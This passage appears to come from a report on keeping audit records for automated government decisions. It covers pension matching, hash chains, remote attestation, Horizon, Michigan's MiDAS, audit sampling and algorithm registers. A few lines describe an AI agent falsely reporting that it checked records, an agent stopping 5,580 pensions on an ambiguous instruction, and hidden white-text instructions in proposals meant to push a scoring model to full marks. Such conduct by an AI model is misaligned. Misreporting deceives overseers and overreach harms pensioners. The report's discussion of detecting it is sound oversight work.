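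For Mrs K, the chain could run as follows. A neighbour told the registrar in the port that a woman of about 70 had died, and the registrar generated entry 5531 from that report. The national register copied the entry, the matching run used the copy to generate the match, and the stop instruction derived from the match. A software log usually begins at the matching run, so it leaves out the first three steps, where a reviewer could learn that the birth year was a guess. PROV's advantage is that it leaves a visible gap where the history stops. It does not guarantee that anybody recorded the earlier steps, and a false statement fits the model as well as a true one.

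Canada's directive on automated decisions gives agencies more practical help with replay. Departments must document the decisions their systems make. If they use proprietary software, they must also secure access to its released versions so that they can test them for an audit, an investigation or a court case. The access requirement addresses the vendor problem, which the AI Act mostly leaves to contracts.

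American federal policy focuses more on AI programmes than on individual decisions. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, requires agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies must document that they follow these practices, but the memorandum does not specify which fields to log for each decision. The National Archives' guidance may let an agency destroy drafts and prompts once a final letter exists, so an agency could comply with both and still be unable to replay a decision.

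### What to add when the source data are thin

A log starts with the data the software received, which may not show the weaknesses of a thin record. The remedy is to log some facts about the source as well. In the table below, the middle column shows the sort of value that software would log in five of the cases already described, and the last column shows the facts about the source that would warn a reader.

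| Case | Value in an ordinary log | Provenance to add |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs K | Dead woman born in 1948 | Registrar worked out the year from a neighbour's guess at her age |
| Child Benefit | Flight out, no flight back | Airlines' list of expected passengers, with no ferry journeys |
| West Bengal | Surname Khalkho | Software converted it from Bangla, with a link to the image of the page |
| Robodebt | Income of $1,000 in each fortnight | Yearly total divided by 26 |
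| Rural pension in Brazil | Requirement not met | Search of the register found no entry |

These additions change how strong a value is as evidence. If the neighbour's guess was equally likely to be any year from two before the true one to two after it, the birth year in entry 5531 has only a one in five chance of being right. The software would then have compared Mrs K's true birth year with one that was probably wrong.

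Many old registers don't record how a clerk knew a fact. The software should then log the basis as "unknown" and treat the fact as it would a guess, so that the doubt affects its decisions. The scheme could allow automatic action only when both birth dates come from documents, and send everyone else a letter first. This would have prevented Mrs K's missed payment.

The software should also log how many pensioners match the same death entry, which requires no outside information. If entry 5531 matches three pensioners, at least two of them are not the dead woman. Logging each match separately would not show this, and the scheme might stop all three pensions.

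Article 26(4) of the AI Act touches on thin data, but it requires only that input data be relevant and sufficiently representative, and only where the deployer controls them. The register of deaths is plainly relevant to pensions, but a pension scheme does not control it. A representative dataset can also contain a wrong entry about one woman.

### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as searching a database, reading a file or sending a letter, until it has finished a task. Suppose the scheme gives an agent the 5,580 matches to clear. For Mrs K, it opens her entry, searches the register, writes a note, drafts a letter and issues a stop instruction. If the log held only a single line with an input and an output, a reviewer would not see the steps where the agent could have gone wrong.

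Each step the agent takes needs its own entry, with a number that links it to the step before. The entry should contain the text given to the model, the tool it called, the exact request, the result, and the authority under which it acted. The tools should write these entries, not the model. An agent could report that it checked a person's payment history without having done so, but an entry from the payments database would show whether the agent had opened it.

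Replay is harder for an agent because an early difference can change every later step. If each step has a 95% chance of repeating exactly, a 20-step task has only a 36% chance of doing so. A replay with the tools still connected could also send Mrs K another letter or stop her pension again. The auditor should disconnect the tools and give the model their recorded results instead, which also makes it possible to test one step at a time.

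An agent can also accidentally make one piece of evidence look like two. For example, it might read in a register that a pensioner has died, write "pensioner deceased" in her case file at step three, and come across that note at step nine. The agent, or an officer who opens the file later, could then count the register and the note as two sources, although the note only repeats the register. Marking each note with the step at which it was written and the entry it came from lets them see that it isn't separate evidence. This matters a great deal in a thin file, where the note may be the longest item.

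*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the International Conference on Machine Learning's site, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and agents share. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation, oversight and the repair of mistakes. For example, a manager might tell the agent to "clear the list", meaning that it should sort the matches for officers to check, and the agent might instead stop 5,580 pensions. Every tool call would be in the log and would have worked as designed. To determine who was at fault, an auditor would need the manager's instruction, the limits on what the agent could do without approval, and any questions it asked people and the answers it received.

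## Whether the record can be trusted

An auditor who finds the manager's instruction in the log still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the pension scheme's log shows that an officer approved Mrs K's match by hand. In June, after Mrs K complained, a manager may have replaced a true entry, "None (scheduled run)", with the officer's name. The log has then lost its integrity. Alternatively, the officer may have reached Mrs K by telephone, approved the match anyway and kept no note of the call. Every entry is then genuine, but the log is incomplete. Or the officer may have ticked "payment history checked" without opening the history. That entry was false from the start, so it lacks fidelity, which no check of the record alone can establish.

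Engineers have good tools for detecting changed entries, but these tools don't solve the other two problems, although agencies sometimes present them as if they did. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the body under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing, however well the body protects it.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry also stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. The software includes that stored fingerprint when it calculates the new entry's own, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

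Suppose, as an example small enough to work by hand, that the log records only how many pensions the software stopped each night. Each night's fingerprint is the remainder when 10 times the previous fingerprint, plus the night's number, is divided by 97. Later, somebody changes the second night's number from 118 to 18 to hide 100 of the stops.

| Night | Pensions stopped | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
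|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 0 × 10 + 204 = 204 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 118, changed to 18 | 10 × 10 + 118 = 218 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 377 | 24 × 10 + 377 = 617 | 35 | 5 |

If the culprit leaves the old fingerprints in place, an auditor who repeats the sums gets 21 for the second night, but the log shows 24. A more careful culprit also recalculates the later fingerprints. The chain is then consistent again, but its final fingerprint is 5 instead of 35, and only someone who had written down the 35 could detect the change.

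Someone could also cheat the toy by changing 118 to 215, which leaves every fingerprint the same. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. But an administrator with full access can still recalculate the fingerprints in a real chain, rebuilding a log of 5,580 entries in well under a second.

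The scheme therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone its staff do not control, such as the national audit office. The fingerprint is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about any pensioner. If the scheme sends it on the first of every month, the copy sent on 1 April covers Mrs K's entry of 3 March, and if the manager edits that entry in June, the chain will no longer match the copy. Somebody who noticed the mistake in mid-March could still rewrite the entry undetected before 1 April, so sending the fingerprint daily is better. The outsider need not be an official body. The American company Surety has printed such fingerprints in The New York Times since the 1990s, so any library with back issues holds a copy.

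Although nobody may alter the log, the scheme can correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. To avoid keeping personal data for ever, it can store the entries separately from the chain of fingerprints and delete an entry when its retention period ends, without breaking the chain.

The chain cannot reveal that an entry was never made, because the software links each entry to the last one it wrote, which leaves no gap. It also cannot reveal a false entry, because true and false entries both get valid fingerprints. To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with records that another party kept for its own purposes. Suppose the bank paid 400,000 pensions in March and 394,400 in April, and nobody joined the scheme or left it for other reasons. If the log holds 5,580 stop instructions, 20 people lost their pensions without an entry.

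### Proving which model ran

An agency could also mislead people by announcing one program and running another. A hash chain would not catch this, because it would preserve either program's results equally well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this problem for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model and scoring guide it declared, but the agency wants to keep both secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model.

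The proposed answer is remote attestation, in which a computer's processor signs a statement of what software it has loaded. It works in four steps:

1. The agency signs and publishes a list of fingerprints for the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and supporting software. The list does not disclose their contents.
2. The agency runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which even the people who operate the machine cannot read or alter. The processor takes a fingerprint of everything loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
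3. A verifier outside the agency checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published list. The verifier also supplies a random number for the processor to sign, so that the agency cannot present an old statement as new.
4. After the model has scored a proposal, the software in the protected area signs a bundle containing the output, a timestamp from an independent service, and fingerprints of the applicant's file and the text that the model read.

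The text may differ from the file because an applicant can hide instructions in a proposal, such as an instruction in white letters to award full marks. Software removes such material before the model reads the proposal and records in the bundle what it found. The agency then adds the bundle to a log arranged as a tree. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on up to a single top value. An outsider who has the top value can confirm that a particular bundle is in the log without reading anyone else's. In a log of 5,580 entries, this takes 13 other fingerprints.

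According to Bicakci, this shows that the approved model processed the declared input and that nobody altered the output afterwards, but not that the model judged well or that the scoring guide was fair. It also depends on trusting the processor's manufacturer and whoever keeps the list of approved fingerprints. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep that list, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design but no working system, and it doesn't measure how much the protection would slow the model down.

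A model can give different scores on different runs, so an official could also run one proposal five times and file only the most convenient bundle, which would still be genuine. To guard against this, the agency would have to number each submission on arrival and account for every run under that number. The agency records the panel's final decision separately, outside the protected area.

Attestation could be valuable where an agency has reasons for secrecy. The Home Office withholds the rules of its immigration tool, IPIC. A regulator who had inspected those rules in private could use attestation to confirm that the same rules were still running months later. Attestation would add little in Mrs K's case, because an auditor can replay a simple matching program and nobody disputes that version 4.2 compared the two entries.

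### What Horizon's audit data showed

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It used no AI. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall between Horizon's figures and the cash they held. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

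Horizon had an audit trail. Fujitsu stored a copy of each branch's transactions and protected it with checksums, a form of fingerprint, so that it could tell a court that nobody had altered the stored data. But the checksums could not stop Horizon from recording a false entry. In 2015 a subpostmaster serving Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. The audit data would have preserved all four entries. Fujitsu later found 112 such duplicates across 88 branches, most of which the Post Office had already corrected.

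The data could also attribute an action to the wrong person. In 2012 the connection failed during a customer's bill payment at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire, and Horizon reversed the payment automatically. The extract that the Post Office normally used in prosecutions made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed it. A Post Office analyst who investigated warned colleagues that the same kind of data could mislead a court.

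The most serious problem was remote access. For years the Post Office told subpostmasters that nobody else could change their accounts. In 2018 and 2019 Mr Justice Fraser heard a case between the Post Office and 555 former subpostmasters over Horizon's reliability (Computer Weekly). He found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the older version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look like the branch's own. A hash chain would not have exposed an insertion, because an insertion adds an entry without changing the old ones. A log of what Fujitsu's staff did would have helped, but until July 2015 the log for its most powerful user accounts recorded only when people logged on and off.

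Staff also avoided creating records. In 2013 the Post Office set up a weekly call to share news of Horizon's faults. Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised on its prosecutions, learned that someone had ordered the minutes destroyed, and warned in writing that this could amount to perverting the course of justice. His warning survived, and the Court of Appeal cited it when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021.

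Hardly any records existed of Capture, a program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked. By March 2026 the Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

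### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the machine had operated properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and the presumption replaced the requirement in 2000. The classic wording of the presumption, quoted in *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023), refers to "mechanical instruments". That wording suits a clock or a weighing machine, which usually fails in ways people notice, much better than accounting software that can be right in thousands of branches and wrong in one.

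A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the organisation that runs the software holds the evidence of faults. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that subpostmasters could not see. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, complained before and during her trial in 2010 that the Post Office had not disclosed enough about Horizon. The judges let the case proceed, and she went to prison.

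The Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor could also have certified Horizon as reliable. But a duty to prove reliability would have forced the Post Office to ask Fujitsu for the error log before prosecuting, which the presumption gave it no reason to do.

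The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* warn of "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove that the computer worked in every case involving its output. Drink-driving and fraud cases depend on such output every day. But Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords, citing a letter from the minister, that France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols (Parallel Parliament). Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, argues in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that reversing the presumption would let courts exclude unreliable evidence efficiently.

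In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. Her narrower March version would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This seems a sensible compromise because it would require proof only in disputed cases. She withdrew it after the minister promised to act through court rules instead. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer's error without access to the system, a problem that no admissibility rule solves by itself.

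Progress on the rules has been slow. In May the committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The draft concerned two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one of which requires proof that information a person typed into a computer was accurate, if the computer's output depends on it. For thin records, enforcing that section would matter more than testing the machine, because a death register can work perfectly and still contain a clerk's guess. But the committee did not discuss the draft at its June meeting. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend the part on hearsay, where the change belongs, and the presumption itself remains.

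Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024 through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act left out about 100 cases that the benefits department brought against subpostmasters with the Post Office's help. In July 2026 campaigners accused the department of delaying its review of these cases, according to Computer Weekly. In July 2025 the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, mainly on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The inquiry found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The government tracks its response to the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated on 13 October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

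### Estonia's two-sided logs

The Post Office and its supplier held every copy of Horizon's records, whereas Estonia spreads copies across agencies. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road, which connects their separate databases. When one agency asks another for a person's details, a server at each end signs the messages and keeps a time-stamped copy. If one agency later deletes or alters its copy, comparing the two agencies' records will reveal the change. Unlike a hash chain, this arrangement can catch some omissions as well as changes.

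The signature identifies the agency, but the name of the official who made the request comes from the agency's own software, so if officials share a password, both logs would show the wrong name. X-Road records only what passes between organisations, so an official who browses the agency's own database leaves a trace only if that database keeps a log.

In 2017 Estonia added the Data Tracker, a page on the state portal where people can see which bodies have looked up their data and when. The health system has a similar log for medical records. Such logs have some effect, because the Data Protection Inspectorate has fined police officers and health workers who looked people up out of curiosity. The fines do not measure how much snooping goes unnoticed. The tracker covers only the databases that have joined it, and it depends on people checking it. In 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, who checks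 whether Estonian law and officials respect the constitution, objected that officials had been looking into people's bank accounts through the enforcement register without a proper legal basis, a practice the tracker had not brought to light.

A tracker would not have helped Mrs K even if her country had one. The scheme received a file of all recent deaths, and the only person the match identified there was the dead woman. It did not look up an entry for Mrs K in the register of deaths, because she had none.

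### How staff respond to record-keeping

All these safeguards assume that staff will keep working as before once they are being recorded. Chappidi and colleagues tested that assumption by surveying 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They found them by recruiting 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and screening them for relevant work. The respondents came from 21 countries. Many worked in commerce, finance or professional services, and most had five years' experience or less.

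| Finding | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| The organisation uses the records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees tried to push back against or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
| The organisation found problems in its own records, such as missing details | 16% |

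Of the 58 who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, and some described colleagues who had become more careful. Others described an "Orwellian feeling" and people who worked less. The paper lists ways in which staff might undermine records, including delaying entries, classifying events sympathetically and falsifying information. Its one concrete account comes from a respondent who had seen people make mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

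The survey cannot show how common such falsification is. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, few of them likely to be benefits officials, and they reported what they had noticed about colleagues, who would presumably hide falsification. But the one account is useful because it shows what would defeat an audit. An auditor who reads only the current values on the day of the visit will see the false ones. If the database added every change to a chained log and sent out the log's fingerprint daily, the auditor could see one set of mass edits just before the last visit and another just after it.

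### Who should write and hold the record

The survey suggests that the people a record measures should not have sole control of it. In the pension scheme, the software can record the match, the input copies and the stop instruction for the officers. Officers must still write their own reasons, because nobody else knows them, but the software can date each reason and save later edits as new entries. The managers responsible for the error rate should not be able to edit the software's entries or the officers' reasons.

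An outside body should hold the fingerprints. It does not need the records themselves, and holding them would create a second store of personal data that could be stolen. The next table shows what each safeguard catches and who has to take part for it to work.

| Safeguard | Who must take part | Entry changed later | Entry never made | Entry false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept in-house | The scheme | Only careless changes | No | No |
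| Hash chain with outside copies | An audit office | Yes, once a copy has gone out | No | No |
| Remote attestation | A verifier and the chip maker | Yes, for the model's output | No | Only if the wrong model or rule ran |
| Logs at both ends of an exchange | The other agency | Yes, if the copies differ | Yes, if one side kept its entry | No |
| Comparison with payments | The bank | Sometimes | Yes, for stopped pensions | Rarely |
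| A letter with the details of the match | Mrs K | Yes, if she keeps it | Sometimes | Often |

The letter is the cheapest of these and covers the column where the others are weakest. If the scheme writes to Mrs K before April, she will have a copy of the match details that no manager can edit in June. She is also the only reader who can tell without checking a record that the match is wrong, because she did not die in the port on 9 January.

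## What appeals, auditors and the public can learn from the records

Mrs K needs her own file while she can still object. An auditor learns little from one file and needs a fair sample of everyone's. Journalists and members of parliament need to know that the matching program exists before they can ask for anything. An agency that keeps good records for one of these readers may have nothing to offer the others. It may also misread the records it has, especially its appeals. The best-documented example is a fraud-detection system in the US state of Michigan.

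### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a $47 million computer system called MiDAS decide whether people on unemployment benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS used fixed rules, and the judge who later heard a lawsuit about it called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes each step of the system's process.

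The software compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It recorded deliberate fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, or if they ticked certain answers, even alongside a statement that any false information was unintentional. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the sum. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the software claimed their tax refunds, and after that the agency could take part of their wages.

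In 2017, under new managers, the agency finished reviewing the findings from this period. The table uses figures from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Cases | Share the review reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Settled earlier on appeal | 4,955 | Not reviewed |
| Never appealed, decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
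| Never appealed, passed by software to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the findings that nobody had appealed, and began refunding $20.8 million. Appeals had settled only one finding in 14. A manager who judged the system in 2015 by the small number of appeals would have thought it was working well.

The agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive it. The penalty depended on intent, which MiDAS could not determine. Investigators did better than the software alone but were still wrong in 44% of cases, perhaps because staff who decided fraud cases worked from the same rules as the software.

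### Why so few people appealed

Many people did not know they had anything to appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarises the claimants' allegations that MiDAS went back through six years of claims and sent questionnaires to online accounts people had stopped using. Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits until June 2013. She admitted later deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming. In May 2015 the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

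Kristen Mendyk had moved, and several of the agency's letters to her came back marked as undeliverable. The agency still took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She was supposed to keep her address up to date, but the returned letters were good evidence that she had not heard about the accusation. The agency could have programmed its software to pause collection whenever a letter came back.

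People who did open their notices could easily misunderstand them. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them. A second, with the same title and form number, accused them of misleading the agency but gave no grounds. The notices did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. State auditors concluded in April 2016 that the agency had to do more to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In a case published on FindLaw, a man named Lucente said he had known about the debt but not about the fraud penalties. He appealed in January 2016, and the agency rejected his appeal eight days later because he had missed the deadline. A judge accepted his reason for being late but upheld the agency's orders.

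Appealing also cost money. Michigan Public (2015) described a claimant, Patterson, who paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes. He won because there was no evidence of fraud, but someone with a smaller debt might sensibly have paid it instead. By April 2015, more than 26,000 cases were waiting for a judge. Some people were probably also afraid, since the state had brought criminal charges in some of these cases. In July 2017 it dropped the charges against 186 people.

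### Why 92% was not the error rate

In February 2016 Michigan's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The trade newsletter OPEN MINDS presented this as a "92% error rate" in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

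The other 92% included cases that judges had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, and a dismissal on procedural grounds need not mean that the accusation was false. People who appeal also differ from those who don't, because people have more reason to go to a hearing if they know they are innocent or have good papers or a lawyer. When the agency checked the cases of people who had not appealed, it reversed 70% of the findings, which was disastrous but lower than 92%.

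In Michigan the appeals made the system look somewhat worse than it was, but they could as easily have made it look better, because very different agencies can have the same appeal results.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 4,000 |
| Wronged people who appeal and win | 300 | 300 |
| Other people who appeal and lose | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate on appeal | 75% | 75% |
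| True error rate | 5% | 40% |

Both schemes can truthfully report 400 appeals and a 75% success rate, but 60% of the wronged people appealed in Scheme A and only 7.5% in Scheme B. If *N* is the number of decisions, *W* is the number of people who win on appeal, and *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal and win, the error rate is *W*/(*aN*). An agency knows *W* and *N* from its own files, but it can learn *a* only by checking people who did not appeal, as Michigan eventually did. Michigan's figures count cases, not people, and one person could have several. If judges treated all 4,955 appealed cases as they treated those in the audit, about 4,600 of some 48,700 wrong findings were overturned on appeal, so *a*, measured in cases, was about 9%. The error rate also cannot be calculated from the 91% success rate in West Bengal's electoral appeals alone.

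### What appeals are good for

Appeals are more useful for learning what goes wrong than how often. Michigan officials refused to explain why MiDAS had accused so many innocent people. Judges' decisions in appeals and internal records that outsiders obtained under the Freedom of Information Act pointed to faulty data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, according to Government Technology. Other requests revealed that MiDAS could not reach older case files, Gongwer reported. The software's output would not have revealed these gaps in the records, and it took hearings to expose them.

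An agency can learn from its appeals whether staff made mistakes only if it records why each appeal succeeded. The Michigan agency argued that hearings often bring out facts that nobody had given it before, so a reversal need not mean that staff made a mistake. That is a reasonable defence, but nobody can test it if the file records only "reversed". One extra field could separate the cases where the claimant brought new evidence from those where the agency already held the evidence or had misapplied the rule. The second group is more useful to an auditor, because the agency can prevent those reversals without asking claimants for anything.

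A person appealing needs her own file before the deadline. The claimants alleged that the agency kept no paper copies when it moved to MiDAS and often did not give people the information behind the accusation. MiDAS did keep a record of the steps it took automatically, marking each one with the word "batch". An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk, but "batch" appeared beside the decisive steps, which took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. This came out years later in a federal lawsuit. If the agency had printed the word on its notices, people who received them would have known, while they could still appeal, that software had made the finding.

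The compensation reached few of the people affected. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited a class action to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, and Bridge Michigan reported that just over 3,000 people shared it. The mediator had detailed records of whose money the agency had seized and how much it had returned, so the date of the first seizure determined who was paid.

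### How many files an auditor needs

To find out how often an agency is wrong, an auditor has to draw files at random from all its decisions, including the ones that nobody challenged. Suppose that 2% of decisions are wrong. A randomly chosen file then has a 98% chance of being sound, and the chance that *n* files are all sound is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants at least a 95% chance of seeing an error, so the chance of seeing none must be no more than 5%:

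0.98<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The auditor therefore needs 149 files. The same calculation gives the sample for other error rates.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The size of the agency hardly affects how many files the auditor needs. A list of 400,000 pensioners requires 149, and the 5,580 whom the software flagged in its first month require about 146.

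An auditor who reads 149 randomly chosen files and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If the auditor finds one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. Measuring a rate takes more files than detecting a problem, though often not many more. With a random sample of 300 of Michigan's unchallenged findings, an auditor could have estimated the share that the agency later reversed, 70%, to within about five percentage points. Ten files would have been enough to reveal a problem, since the chance that all ten were sound was about six in a million. The agency could have run this check in the first months of 2014.

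Checking the ten cases would have required evidence from outside MiDAS, for example from phone calls to each claimant and employer. Running the same rules again would have produced the same ten findings of fraud.

An average can also hide a group with much worse results. Michigan's 70% combined 85% for the software's own decisions with 44% for those that investigators had seen. An auditor comparing two groups needs a large enough sample from each. A scheme with ten districts would need 1,490 files, 149 from each, to have the same 95% chance in every district.

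Michigan replaced its whole benefits system with a platform called MiUI on 9 November 2026 (Briscoe 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Given what seems to have happened to the data in the previous changeover, comparing a random sample of old and new files early on would be a simple precaution.

### Files that nobody can reconstruct

The calculation so far assumes the auditor can tell whether each decision was right. Suppose instead that an auditor samples 300 of the pension scheme's decisions, and staff cannot reconstruct 60 of them because a clerk overwrote the entries or nobody knows which rule was in force. Of the other 240, 12 are wrong.

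| What the auditor assumes about the 60 | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All were right | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| They were wrong as often as the rest | 12 of 240 | 5% |
| All were wrong | 72 of 300 | 24% |

The auditor can conclude only that the sample's error rate is between 4% and 24%, depending on how many of the 60 missing files contain errors. Dropping those files and reporting 5% could mislead, because files often go missing for reasons connected with mistakes. For example, a case that passed between three offices is more likely both to lose its papers and to be decided wrongly. Dropping missing files also rewards carelessness or deliberate loss, since a scheme that lost the 12 files with errors would report an error rate of zero.

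A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the gap between the limits always equals the share of files that are missing, here 20 percentage points. If the auditor drew 3,000 files and found the same proportions, with 600 missing and 120 wrong, the limits would still be 4% and 24%. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 2% to 29% when the auditor generalises from the 300 files to all the scheme's decisions.

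Only new evidence can close the gap. If the auditor telephones the 60 pensioners, settles 45 of the cases and finds nine more errors, between 21 and 36 of the 300 decisions were wrong, or 7% to 12%. This work is slow and gets harder as people move or die, so the scheme would do better to keep the entries in the first place.

An audit report can give both the share of decisions the auditor knows to be wrong and the share nobody can check. Some auditors might prefer to count every missing file as an error, which is a fair judgement on the agency, since it cannot justify a decision it cannot reconstruct, but a poor estimate of how many people lost money they were owed. Britain's National Audit Office faced a milder form of this problem when HMRC could not say how many families had received its longest letter.

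### Public registers of government systems

Appeals and audits are of little use if nobody outside the agency knows a system exists, so several governments publish registers of their algorithms. Canada released its first register for the whole federal government in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry.

| What the Canadian register contains | Figure |
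|---|---|
| Systems | 409 |
| Organisations with an entry | 42 of more than 200 |
| Systems intended for government staff | 86.3% |
| Systems that use personal information | 21.4% |
| Systems with no stated data source | 24.4% |
| Systems still in development | 44% |
| Systems in production | 39% |

Software used by staff can still greatly affect the public. The Canada Border Services Agency uses a name-matching tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list, and produces ranked matches and security flags. It is similar to the program that stopped Mrs K's pension, but much larger. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a match, which is what a wrongly flagged traveller would most want to know. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures.

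The register does not list Chinook, the spreadsheet tool for visa applications, at least under that name. The immigration department has always maintained that Chinook contains no AI, so leaving it out may be consistent with the register's purpose. This is a good reason not to define a register's scope by the word "AI", because MiDAS, Robodebt and Mrs K's matching program could all be left out on the same ground.

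The study covered only the register and did not include visits to departments, so it cannot show how many systems are missing, and some of the 160 or so absent organisations may have nothing to declare. Its account of what the entries leave out also depends on interpretation, although the missing data sources can simply be counted. A reader who doesn't know where a system gets its data can't check whether the records behind it are thin.

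The British and Dutch registers use broader definitions. Britain's covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or that deal with the public directly, and the Dutch one includes simple rule-based programs if their effects are serious enough. The pension scheme's matching program could belong on either. The British template has headings for human review, staff training and appeals, and the Dutch one covers human intervention and the legal basis, so both include some of what Das and colleagues found missing in Canada.

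The British and Dutch registers differ in who has to take part. In 2024 Britain made publication a requirement for central government departments but left councils and police forces to choose. The Dutch register opened in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. It was open to municipalities and other public bodies as well as ministries, but entries were voluntary at first. The Dutch coverage is probably more useful to citizens, since local offices make many of the decisions that affect people directly, while the British rule makes it easier to blame a department for a gap. Neither register's headings guarantee a useful answer, as Illingworth found when looking for the accuracy of the Disclosure and Barring Service's AI summaries.

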